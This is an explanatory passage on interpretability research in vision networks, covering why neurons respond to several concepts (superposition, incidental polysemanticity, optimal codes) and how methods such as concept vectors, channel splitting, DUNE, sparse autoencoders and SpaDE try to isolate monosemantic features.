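The figures are the share of cells whose best picture reached the target, measured against the cell's predicted responses to natural images. Only non-sparse cells count towards the two lower targets. In V4, descriptions of suppressing images worked as well as those of activating ones, which would be unlikely if the least activating images were an arbitrary collection.

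The patterns that suppress V1 cells were harder to describe. Lad and colleagues suggest that words and image generators may be too imprecise for features such as exact orientation, or that many different patterns suppress a V1 cell, so one description covers only some of them.

The monkeys never saw the generated pictures, so the percentages measure success in the digital twin. The screening photographs, the image generator and the V4 twin also all rely heavily on ImageNet-like images, which could make the descriptions look more accurate than they are. The random photographs share some of that advantage and still score far lower, but this comparison doesn't establish whether the descriptions would hold for other kinds of image. The test also covers only the two tails, which leaves open whether a V4 cell near its resting rate is responding to both features at once or to neither.

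## Why a neuron comes to respond to several concepts

A neuron with cats at one end of its scale and cars at the other represents two concepts with one number. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known explanation for such sharing. A layer may need to represent more features than it has neurons, where a feature is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. The layer can still give each feature its own direction, but the directions have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

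### Overlapping directions

Two directions are orthogonal if the projection of one onto the other is 0. A layer with n neurons can have only n orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n. Features that use nearly orthogonal directions interfere with each other. When one feature is present, its projection onto another feature's direction isn't quite 0, as if a little of that other feature were present too.

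To find out when a network accepts this cost, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data. The input is a list x of n feature strengths. Each is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a high S makes the features sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

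h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and multiplying by Wᵀ projects h onto every feature's direction. Training adjusts W and the constants b to minimise the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

Without the final ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, it can store more features when they are sparse. In one example with five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and ignored the others. When features were absent 80% of the time, the trained network stored four of them as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

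The ReLU helps because it turns negative interference into 0, so this interference causes no error when only one feature is present. A negative constant can also remove small positive interference, but it distorts weak features. In a regular pentagon, each unit direction has a projection of 0.31 onto its neighbours. Suppose the network lengthens the directions so that a feature at full strength scores 1.45 on its own direction, and sets the constants to −0.45. The output is then 1 for that feature and 0 for its neighbours, but at half strength the feature's output is 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks used only a slight negative constant.

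### Three concepts on two neurons

In an invented example, a layer with two neurons has to represent cats, cars and flowers. It represents them with directions 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The scores in the table are the projections onto these directions after the final ReLU.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat score | Car score | Flower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
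| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cat's projection onto the car direction is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The network therefore recovers any concept perfectly when it appears alone, but it recovers two concepts at half strength when they appear together, and it can't distinguish an image containing all three from an empty one.

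Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often concepts appear together. Suppose each concept appears independently in a fraction p of images, always at full strength. The layer could use the triangle, or give one concept its own neuron and put the other two at opposite ends of the second neuron's range. It could also drop one concept and always predict its average.

| Arrangement | Average squared error | With p = 0.1 | With p = 0.5 |
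|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1.5p² + 1.5p³ | 0.017 | 0.56 |
| One concept alone, two at opposite ends | 2p² | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| Drop one concept | p(1 − p) | 0.090 | 0.25 |

All three are equally good at p = 1/3. The triangle is best for rarer concepts, and dropping one is best for more common ones.

In the triangle, neuron 1 responds more strongly to cats than to cars or flowers, while neuron 2 doesn't respond to cats and has cars and flowers at opposite ends of its range. But rotating the triangle changes what each neuron responds to without affecting the scores.

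| Rotation | Neuron 2, cat | Neuron 2, car | Neuron 2, flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| 15° | 0.26 | 0.71 | −0.97 |
| 30° | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

At 30°, the responses to cats and cars overlap completely. At 15°, the response to cats falls between the response to background images, which is 0, and the response to cars. Superposition can therefore produce responses that overlap, sit at opposite ends of the range, or sit at separate levels, depending on how the directions line up with the neurons.

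These levels can overlap, though, because concepts vary in strength. If cats and cars range evenly from barely visible to full strength, cats at 15° produce activations from 0 to 0.26 and cars produce activations from 0 to 0.71. A faint car can then produce the same activation as a clear cat. If both always have a strength between 0.8 and 1, their activation ranges don't overlap.

### When the neurons have a ReLU of their own

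Nothing in the toy network favors one rotation over another, because its two middle neurons have no ReLU. Neurons in most vision networks do have a ReLU, so at 30° both neurons would output 0 for a flower, just as they do for the background. Elhage and colleagues describe networks that avoided losing this distinction by raising the neurons' constants, when the middle layer had adjustable constants.

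When they added a ReLU to the middle layer without such constants, many neurons represented a single feature. Making the features sparser produced more polysemantic neurons, and one network could contain both kinds. They trained 1,000 versions of each of these very small networks and showed the one with the lowest error, so the results describe the best solutions more reliably than typical ones.

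They also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 features, a task that requires the ReLU. Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its primary feature, while weaker ones would come from a mixture. This resembles ResNet-50's neuron 136, which responds to snow at high activations and dogs at lower ones. But the primary feature's activation range would include the secondary features' range, because a faint instance of the primary feature also produces a weak activation.

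Under superposition, which concepts share a neuron should also depend on how often they appear together. In the toy networks, features that never appeared together tended to interfere, with opposite directions favored, while features that often appeared together got orthogonal directions if there was room. Cat faces and car fronts share neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which fits this pattern because they rarely fill the same small patch of a photograph, although both activate the neuron rather than having opposite effects on it.

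Common features can merge instead. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension. When both features were important and not very sparse, the best solution could give them nearly equal weights, so the single number mostly represented their sum. Such a neuron responds to both features in the same range, and no other neuron in the layer can separate them.

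### Sharing without a shortage of neurons

A neuron can be polysemantic even if the layer has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Suppose two neurons represent cats as (0.71, 0.71) and cars as (0.71, −0.71). The directions are orthogonal, so later layers can recover both concepts without interference, but the first neuron responds equally to cats and cars. It does so because the concept directions are not aligned with individual neurons, rather than because of superposition. Bau and colleagues found far fewer concept detectors after rotating a layer's axes, so trained networks do tend to align features with neurons, but only partially. Mixed neurons are even useful for some calculations. For example, a layer can multiply two quantities using the identity 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)², which requires neurons that respond to their sum and difference.

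Several features can also come to share a neuron by chance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on this "incidental polysemanticity", which arises in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Because weights start out random, several features may begin closest to the same neuron. Penalties that favour sparse activations, or noise in the neurons, can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also distinguishes noise from a shortage of dimensions as a cause of sharing.

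Spare neurons make such collisions less common but don't eliminate them. If 100 features were randomly assigned to 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would still share a neuron. In a network like the toy model, two features that both raise a neuron's response would be mistaken for each other, so training creates pressure to separate them. If one raises the response and the other lowers it, the final ReLU removes the interference, and that pressure largely disappears. Incidental sharing is therefore probably more likely to last when the two concepts push the neuron's response in opposite directions.

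Non-linear coding is the clearest route to separate ranges. Elhage and colleagues give a formula that packs two numbers x and y, each from 0 up to 1, into a single number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z,

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. With Z = 3, the thirds of the scale for t show whether x is low, middling or high, and the position within a third gives y. "Middling x" is thus a concept confined to the middle range, and "high y" occupies three separate ranges. If x and y are evenly spread, a decoder recovers y exactly and x with an average squared error of 1/108. Keeping only one of the two numbers gives an error of 1/12 on the other, nine times as much.

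The method requires sudden jumps, which ReLU networks can't make, but they can use steep slopes instead. The method still beat linear compression when each slope covered a tenth of the range. But Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such codes widely.

| Cause | Does it need more features than neurons? | What it predicts for one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Yes | Overlapping responses, opposite ends or nested ranges; separate ranges if strengths vary little |
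| Merged features | Yes | Overlapping responses |
| Orthogonal features not aligned with neurons | No | The same patterns as superposition |
| Incidental sharing | No | Overlapping responses or opposite ends, probably more often the latter |
| Non-linear coding | Not necessarily | Separate ranges, possibly several for one concept |

A list of the concepts that activate a neuron can't show why it responds to several. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sets a stricter test for superposition. The features' directions must overlap, and the layer must have more recoverable features than neurons.

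### The best possible code

Elhage and colleagues made the compression h = Wx linear, so their basic model couldn't learn a non-linear code that works better. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) work out the best code for a classifier that can use any continuous encoder. They assume that n underlying variables z₁, …, zₙ produce each image. The network turns the image into m activations, h(z), then into class probabilities with a linear readout U followed by softmax. The true probabilities are softmax(W*z). The important quantity is n′, the rank of W*, which is the number of independent combinations of the variables that affect the labels.

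If m is at least n′, every solution with the lowest possible loss has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W*,

where ν(z) is a part of the activations that the readout ignores. A network with this many neurons can match the true probabilities exactly. For any two classes y and k, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities must then be the same in the network as in the true rule:

(u_y − u_k) · h(z) = (w_y − w_k) · z,

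where u and w are the rows of U and W* for each class. The right side is linear in z, so h must be linear too in every direction that the readout uses. This doesn't make single neurons pure, because each may still be a weighted sum of many variables.

If m is smaller than n′, the best encoder is non-linear except in special cases. A linear encoder would give identical activations to some images that should get different class probabilities. Zhou and Klindt prove that a network can do better with a non-linear encoder.

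The third result gives each neuron its own variable. It applies when m = n = n′, neither the variables nor the activations can be negative, and the network chooses the solution with the lowest energy, defined as the average of the summed squared activations. Then

h(z) = DPz,

where P only reorders the variables and D multiplies each by a positive number.

For example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. A neuron equal to z₁ has a variance of 1 and an energy of 2. A neuron equal to 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂ has the same variance but an energy of 3, because the product of two positive variables adds to the average square. If negative activations were allowed, a second neuron equal to 0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂ would have an energy of only 1, and the mixed pair would have a total energy of 4, the same as two pure neurons. When negative activations are banned,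 this second neuron is not available to offset the higher energy of the first.

The assumptions are strong:

- For all three results, a fixed, continuous and reversible process turns the variables into images, the labels follow the softmax rule, and training finds the best possible solution.
- The result for too few neurons also requires the variables to fill a region of their space.
- For one variable per neuron, the class comes first and determines the distribution of the variables. Within a class, each variable independently follows an exponential distribution. The classes are equally common and have equal entropy.
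- That result also holds the total variance within classes fixed, so that the network can't save energy by shrinking all its activations.

A separate result connects the theory to superposition. An image may have many more variables than there are combinations relevant to its label. Even so, the activations contain enough information to recover every variable if few variables are active at once and the combinations keep different sets of active variables distinguishable. Zhou and Klindt propose that this explains why sparse autoencoders work.

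### Non-linear and non-monotonic

The theorem about too few neurons doesn't show that concepts occupy middle ranges, because it doesn't establish which kind of non-linear code the best encoder uses. A hump is one of many possibilities. ReLU and responses that level off are also non-linear, but they never fall as their input rises.

Linear codes don't guarantee monotonic features either. The first invented neuron has a linear code for cars and cats, yet cars are most common in the middle of its scale.

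### Tests on artificial data

To test the result for too few neurons, Zhou and Klindt set n′ to 8 and varied the number of neurons from 2 to 10. With fewer than 8, a non-linear encoder matched the true probabilities better than a linear one for all three distributions they tried for the variables. With 8 or more, both encoders matched the probabilities almost perfectly. This supports the predicted threshold well, but they measured only the fit to the probabilities, not the shape of any neuron's response.

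To test for pure neurons, they used five variables, five neurons and 100 classes. They paired each neuron with a variable and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 means one variable per neuron. In every condition, the activations recovered the variables almost perfectly up to linear mixing. In the main comparison, which had no energy penalty, neurons moved towards purity only when sparse, non-negative variables were combined with ReLU outputs, and they did so slowly. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped considerably.

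| Weight decay | Runs reaching 0.90 within a million updates | Median final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 |

Without weight decay, most networks still had partly mixed neurons after a million updates, even though they had exactly enough neurons to avoid mixing. A theorem about the best solution doesn't prove that training will reach it, so incidental polysemanticity remains possible.

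Further tests changed one assumption at a time, with weight decay at 0.03. Making the variables moderately dependent on one another barely changed the score. Giving the variables negative values lowered it from 0.994 to 0.770 when 10% of the signs were flipped, and to 0.049 when half were. A network whose activations could be negative still scored 0.968, so non-negative activations weren't essential in this experiment, although the proof assumes them.

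Zhou and Klindt also tried to recover 16 variables from eight neurons. They trained a linear encoder, then searched its activations for sparse components without using the true variables. The correlation score was about 0.86 when only one variable was active at a time, and notably lower when two or three were.

### Tests on vision models and macaque cells

Nobody knows the true variables behind photographs, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If two systems have each isolated the same variables, a pure neuron in one should have a close match in the other. They used the Machine Interpretability Score as a stand-in for purity and measured each neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other system.

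Across four vision models, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, the two measures were positively correlated in all 12 comparisons. This agrees with the prediction but only weakly supports the theorems, because common, easily recognised patterns could also produce neurons that are both interpretable and recurring. Polysemantic neurons can also get high interpretability scores.

The biological data came from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, with 110 neurons from one and 58 from the other. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that many such cells respond to combinations of properties, which neuroscientists usually call "mixed selectivity". The correlations for the two animals were 0.158 (p = 0.099) and 0.135 (p = 0.31). Neither is statistically significant, so the recordings don't confirm the prediction.

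The vision models also don't meet the conditions for one variable per neuron. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, n′ can be at most 999, because only differences between class scores affect the probabilities. The ResNet-50 layer in the test has 2,048 neurons, which would be enough for the part of the code used by the readout to be linear if the other assumptions held. But pure neurons are guaranteed only when there are exactly as many neurons as variables, and this layer has at least 1,049 too many.

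## Whether directions separate concepts better than neurons

Real vision networks are unlikely to meet Zhou and Klindt's conditions for one variable per neuron. Even so, a direction, or weighted combination of mixed neurons, may respond to cats alone. Some researchers look for such directions by splitting one mixed neuron into parts, and others by learning a new set of directions for the whole layer.

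### Splitting one neuron

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 images that most activated a neuron in a late layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. For each image, they recorded the activations of all 2,048 channels in the layer. They grouped images with similar activations, dropped outliers and groups of fewer than five images, and averaged the activations within each remaining group. Each average, scaled to length 1, is a concept vector.

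Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method gave it one vector for each. Neuron 1 responded to underwater images. It had one vector for scenes such as coral and another for scuba divers, but only a single vector after O'Mahony and colleagues raised the distance at which groups merge. Whether the neuron counts as mixed therefore depends on that distance, much as the classification of the neuron that responded to turtles and divers depended on human judgement.

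Eight people looked at images with high projections onto these vectors. They always picked out the image that didn't belong, and agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. O'Mahony and colleagues also report that the images in a group project more strongly onto their concept vector than onto the neuron. This must be true on average, because a group of vectors has its largest average projection along the direction of its own mean.

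Concept vectors describe what a neuron responds to, but their projections don't add up to the neuron's activation. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, rebuild the activation exactly. Their example is channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, which contributes to the classes "digital clock" and "cauliflower". For each class, they measured how much every channel in the previous layer contributes to channel 1660. The two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same mix of inputs. Hesse and colleagues treat a channel as polysemantic if this similarity is below 0.5. A channel that detects a feature common to two dog breeds should draw on similar inputs for both, and so count as monosemantic.

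They then replace the channel with three copies:

- The first lacks the inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers.
- The second lacks the inputs that matter mainly for clocks.
- The third has only the remaining inputs, which the first two both contain. The network subtracts it so that these inputs count once.

Across all the channels that met the criterion, the first copy averaged 114% of the original activation on new images of the first class, and the second copy averaged −9%. On images of the second class, the first copy averaged −21% and the second 125%. The test covered both classes at every level of activation, which is unusual in this literature, but it included no images from outside those classes. The method also needs class labels and handles only two concepts at a time.

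*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. If a neuron has weights w and the previous layer has activations q, input j contributes wⱼqⱼ. DUNE computes these contributions wherever the neuron fires most strongly and clusters them, and each cluster becomes a subunit. Each weight goes to the subunit or subunits that clearly use it most, or is shared equally among all of them if none stands out. The subunits' weights therefore add up to the original weights, and their outputs add up to the original activation before the ReLU.

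Suppose the invented neuron with cars in the middle has activation a = 2p + 4q, where p is 1 for a car, q is 1 for a cat, and both are otherwise 0. Splitting it into the subunits 2p and 4q gives each concept its own monotonic feature, so cars no longer lie between two other groups. But if the strongest activations all come from cats, every contribution comes from q, so DUNE finds only one cluster and doesn't split the neuron. Including more activations per neuron would help DUNE detect the cars.

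Even a perfect split doesn't change what the network can do, because the next layer still receives only the sum a, not p and q separately. The subunits show what went into the neuron, but how later layers use a middle range is still an open question.

### Learning directions with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder ignores the boundaries between neurons and looks for directions that describe the layer's activations economically. If h is the list of a layer's activations, the encoder and decoder are

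z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c) and ĥ = Dz + b.

Each row of E is the direction that one SAE unit reads, and each column of D is the direction that the unit adds back to the reconstruction ĥ. The constants b and c shift the activations and the units' thresholds. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

so the SAE has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping the units' total output low. A higher λ favours fewer active units. A TopK SAE instead keeps the K largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A Matryoshka SAE must also produce reasonable reconstructions from its first few units alone, which encourages those units to represent broad features.

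An SAE doesn't remove all interference, though. In the earlier example with three concepts on two neurons, SAE units along the three concept directions would recover a concept perfectly when it appears alone, but would recover a cat and a car at only half strength when they appear together.

### Human judgements of learned directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with learned directions, using the test in which people see nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. They recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of 392.

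They used non-negative matrix factorisation rather than an SAE to find directions. This method approximates a table A of activations, with one row per image, as ZDᵀ, where all entries of Z and D are non-negative. The columns of D are the directions, and Z records how much of each direction each image contains. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

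| Network | Neurons, correct answers | Learned directions, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, weak images matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, weak images matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If the strong images mostly show monkeys and the weak ones don't, a participant can choose the monkey without noticing what the neuron detects. To prevent this, Colin and colleagues looked for weak images from the same ImageNet categories as the strong ones, or from related categories, though by their own inspection they succeeded only partly. With these images, the advantage of learned directions in ResNet-50 grew from about 5 to 9 percentage points, so the shortcut doesn't explain it.

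The directions affected the networks' class scores at least as much as the neurons did. Participants did equally well with neurons from ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but they did better with directions from ResNet-50 than with those from VGG-16. ResNet-50's directions are spread over more neurons, so tests of single neurons may have understated how interpretable it is.

This is good evidence that a clearer direction usually exists near a given neuron, but weaker evidence about whole dictionaries, because the test left out each neuron's other nine directions. Colin and colleagues also ranked only 2,900 images for each direction, chosen by how strongly or weakly they activated the original neuron. That pool could miss unrelated images that activate the direction but not the neuron, which would make the direction look purer than it is.

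In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had earlier compared neurons and directions without new human participants. They studied 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used k-means to group images with similar patterns of activation and took the centre of each group as a direction. They then used a model of visual similarity to score each neuron and direction by how alike its five most activating images were. The k-means directions scored higher than both the neurons and the directions from an SAE.

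They then tested the same model on a version of the human task, first with images from the whole activation range and then with images from progressively narrower bands around the middle, down to the 45th to 55th percentiles. Accuracy fell for both neurons and directions but remained higher for directions, most clearly when similarity was based on colour and least clearly when it was based on category. Klindt and colleagues found much the same in recordings from 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques.

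K-means directions also had an advantage over neurons in an untrained network. Grouping images by any rich set of measurements tends to put similar images together, even if the network's weights are random. The advantage matters to someone who wants readable directions, but it doesn't by itself show that training stored concepts along them.

### Scoring every unit of an SAE

An SAE may have tens of thousands of units, far too many for human tests. Pach and colleagues therefore introduced the MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). It measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other:

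MS = Σ rₙₘsₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ, summed over all pairs of different images n and m.

Here sₙₘ is the similarity of the two images as measured with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The weight rₙₘ is the product of the unit's two activations, rescaled so that the unit's lowest activation is 0 and its highest is 1. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. But the paper's text describes a weighted average, and the printed formula could hardly produce the scores of 1.00 that the paper reports.

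In a test of the score against human judgment, 71 people answered 1,000 questions about pairs of units, and each question received three answers. For each pair, people saw the 16 images that most activated each unit and chose the more coherent set. The majority choice agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% for pairs with nearly equal scores to 94% for pairs with the largest differences.

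Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers of CLIP's image encoder. In the final layer, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best unit of a Matryoshka SAE with as many units as the layer has neurons scored 0.82, and about 90% of its units scored higher than the original neurons. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on having more units. An SAE with 64 times as many units had a best score of 1.00, but its typical unit scored lower than the typical unit of the SAE with four times as many.

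The size of the gap needs careful interpretation because a unit's score depends on how close to zero its output is for unrelated images, as well as on how similar the images that activate it are. Suppose cats make up 1% of the images, any two cats have a similarity of 0.6, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A unit that outputs 1 for cats and 0 for the rest scores 0.6. A neuron that outputs 1 for cats and 0.5 for nearly everything else scores about 0.0002, because pairs of unrelated images dominate the average. A threshold of 0.75 separates cats perfectly in both cases. CLIP's original neurons take positive and negative values on most images, so rescaling gives many ordinary images a middling weight, which may partly explain these neurons' near-zero scores.

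Bağcı and colleagues make a broader comparison on DINOv2, with eight times as many learned units as neurons. Their measures include the coherence of the images that activate each unit most strongly and Oikarinen and Weng's simulation score for a single concept. The simulation score covers all the images and is multiplied by 100 here. The last two columns show how well each method preserves the network, first by the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces, then by the classification accuracy when the network uses the reproduced activations.

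| Units | Coherence | Simulation | Variation reproduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36 | 10 | 100% | 84.3% |
| ReLU SAE | 19 | 11 | 48% | 77.6% |
| TopK SAE | 48 | 27 | 89% | 82.2% |
| Archetypal SAE | 52 | 33 | 85% | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 57 | 32 | 90% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 65 | 34 | 100% | 84.3% |

The better SAEs score roughly three times as high as the original neurons on simulation, so their advantage extends beyond the strongest images. The basic ReLU SAE shows no such improvement, and its strongest images are less coherent than those of the neurons. Whether learned directions are better therefore depends heavily on the method used to learn them. DUNE leads the Archetypal SAE on simulation by about one point, with a standard deviation of 0.85 between runs, so the two are hard to distinguish. Even DUNE's score is only a correlation of 0.34, so a one-concept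 description accounts for about 12% of the variation in a typical unit's activation.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues are more sceptical in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They tested 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset, using a method adapted from one for language models. They divide each image into 16 squares, and a captioning model describes every square. A language model reads the captions and activations for five of the images that activate a unit most strongly, and proposes a concept for the unit. It then predicts the unit's activation on every square of five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

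Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. They did not correlate strongly with the MonoSemanticity score, the accuracy of the reconstruction, or any other standard measure, so the best SAE by one of these measures may be a poor one by another. Scrambling the captions brought the test score down to about zero, which shows that the captions carry information. There is little evidence that the scoring matches human judgement. In a survey with 16 people and two SAE units, the correlation between the language model's scores and people's was 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

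Two features of the study make its negative findings harder to generalise. In the ReLU SAEs, about half of all units were active at once, so the representations were not very sparse. The MonoSemanticity scores, between 0.0004 and 0.106, were far below those of Pach and colleagues. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that they trained on image patches, while the earlier SAEs used whole-image representations. The formula may also have lowered the scores. For every model and dataset, the SAE with the fewest active units had the lowest score and the one with the most had the highest. Dividing by the number of pairs would produce this pattern. If they used that version of the formula, their scores aren't comparable with those of Pach and colleagues. Their main comparison also leaves out the original neurons, so it is evidence about the quality of vision SAEs but not about whether neurons are better.

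### Which activations these comparisons cover

| Comparison | Images that decide the result |
|---|---|
| Concept vectors, human check | Images with the highest projections |
| Channel splitting | All validation images of two classes |
| K-means directions | The top 5 for the similarity score; bands around the middle in the second test |
| Non-negative factorisation, human test | Strong images, with weak ones for contrast |
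| MonoSemanticity score | All images, weighted by activation; the top 16 in the human check |
| DUNE and SAEs on DINOv2 | The strongest for coherence; all images for simulation |
| Caption test for vision SAEs | The 10 strongest and 5 random ones |

The two human tests of directions used only extreme images, so people have confirmed little except that learned directions are clearer at the top of their range. The simulation score supports the same conclusion for the whole range, but it relies on a correlation to which images with average activation contribute nothing. Klindt and colleagues come closest to testing the middle. However, their test involves picking which of two images activates a direction more, so it favours directions along which appearance changes steadily and wouldn't reveal a concept that appears only at middle activations.

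### What one direction cannot isolate

A ReLU unit in an SAE fires when its weighted sum is above zero. This happens for all activations on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that an SAE's design therefore limits which concepts it can find. A ReLU unit can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

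Cars fail this requirement on the invented neuron because their activations lie between those of background and cats. Only cars would activate both a unit that fires above 1 and a unit that fires below 3. The SAE would keep the information across these two units, but a researcher who inspects one unit at a time would find no unit specific to cars.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the argument with artificial clusters of points in two dimensions. A straight line could separate a cluster far from the origin from the rest, but not one close to it. For a distant cluster, the best ReLU unit had an F1 score of 1. For a cluster near the origin, no ReLU unit exceeded 0.5, which is the score of a unit that fires for the right cluster and for two others of the same size. JumpReLU units, which stay at zero until their input passes a learned threshold, had the same limit because they also fire on one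 side of a straight line. TopK units were more flexible, since only the K units with the largest values fire, but they still did poorly on the inner cluster.

The limit applies to whether a unit fires, but the unit's activation value may hold more information, as a middle range did for the invented neuron. Suppose one concept fills a disc of radius 1 and another lies on a ring of radius 4 around it. The table shows what share of the ring each rule also accepts when it must accept the whole disc.

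| Rule | Share of the ring admitted |
|---|---|
| One unit is active | At least 58% |
| One unit's activation lies in a range | 16% |
| Two perpendicular units' activations both lie in a range | 0% |
| The distance from the centre is at most 1 | 0% |

A range of values along one direction is enough to separate a concept that lies between two others on a line, but a concept surrounded by a ring of others needs more than one direction or a different kind of unit.

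Hindupur and colleagues built such a unit. In their SpaDE autoencoder, each unit i has a prototype Wᵢ, a point in the space of activations, and responds according to how close the input is to it:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖h − Wᵢ‖²), taken over all units i.

Sparsemax turns a list of numbers into the nearest list that has no negative entries and adds up to 1. Units far from the input usually output exactly zero. With λ = 1 and prototypes at 0, 2 and 4 on the invented neuron, the middle unit is zero up to an activation of 0.75, reaches 1 at 1.25, stays there until 2.75, and returns to zero at 3.25. Cars, which are a non-monotonic feature of the neuron, are a monotonic feature of a SpaDE unit. In the test with artificial clusters, SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 for both kinds of cluster.

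Hindupur and colleagues also trained the four kinds of SAE on DINOv2's activations for ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's units matched the classes best, with perfect scores for four of them, including tench (a fish) and gas pump. This is suggestive, but classes that never overlap suit a method whose unit activations must add up to a fixed total. A low score for the ReLU SAE also shows only that training didn't find a unit that isolates the class. A flat boundary might still do so. They don't present SpaDE as the best SAE in general, and they warn that its units may become too specialised and that concepts may not be separable by distance.

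### Regions and features with several dimensions

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* argues more generally that directions aren't monosemantic. In a ReLU network, each combination of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region of the input space, called a polytope. Within one polytope, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so a step in a given direction always has the same effect. Crossing into another polytope switches some neuron on or off, which can change that effect.

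The earlier hump built from three ReLU neurons is a simple example. The output for "car" rises as the activation goes from 1 to 2 and falls as it goes from 2 to 3, so the label "more car-like" fits the first region but not the second. The argument shows that a direction's meaning can change, but not how often it does. A large network has an enormous number of polytopes, and crossing from one to the next may change the output only slightly.

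A single direction also can't fully represent some concepts, such as a curve's orientation. If a layer represents the angle θ by cos θ and sin θ, all orientations form a circle. A unit that reads one direction in the plane of that circle responds equally to equal tilts left and right of its preferred orientation, as a curve neuron does, so recovering the angle takes at least one more direction. An SAE would probably cover the circle with many units, each for a narrow range of angles, and a list of those units wouldn't show that they belong to the same circle.

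Hindupur and colleagues found a related limitation using five artificial concepts that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs, which use the same number of active units, K, for every input, reproduced 80% of a concept's variation only when K was larger than the concept's number of dimensions, so no single small K suited all five. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE autoencoders used more units for concepts with more dimensions.

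The clearest real examples they cite, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, come from language models. In vision, *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a 2025 study of DINOv2 led by Thomas Fel, found pairs of opposing directions in an SAE. A ReLU unit responds to only one side of an axis, so an SAE needs two units for a feature with two meaningful ends. Someone who inspects those units separately would count two concepts and miss the single scale that connects them. The study also proposes that DINOv2 builds its representations from mixtures of typical examples, in which case a concept would be a region between those examples, not one direction.

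Block-sparse methods use groups of directions as their basic units. The interpretability company Goodfire takes this approach in its block-sparse featurizers, which select whole blocks of directions at once. A block of two directions could represent a curve's orientation as a point on a circle, which would preserve its angle. Blocks are harder to read than single directions, because a researcher has to map images across a block instead of ranking them along one direction.

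### Single directions as approximations

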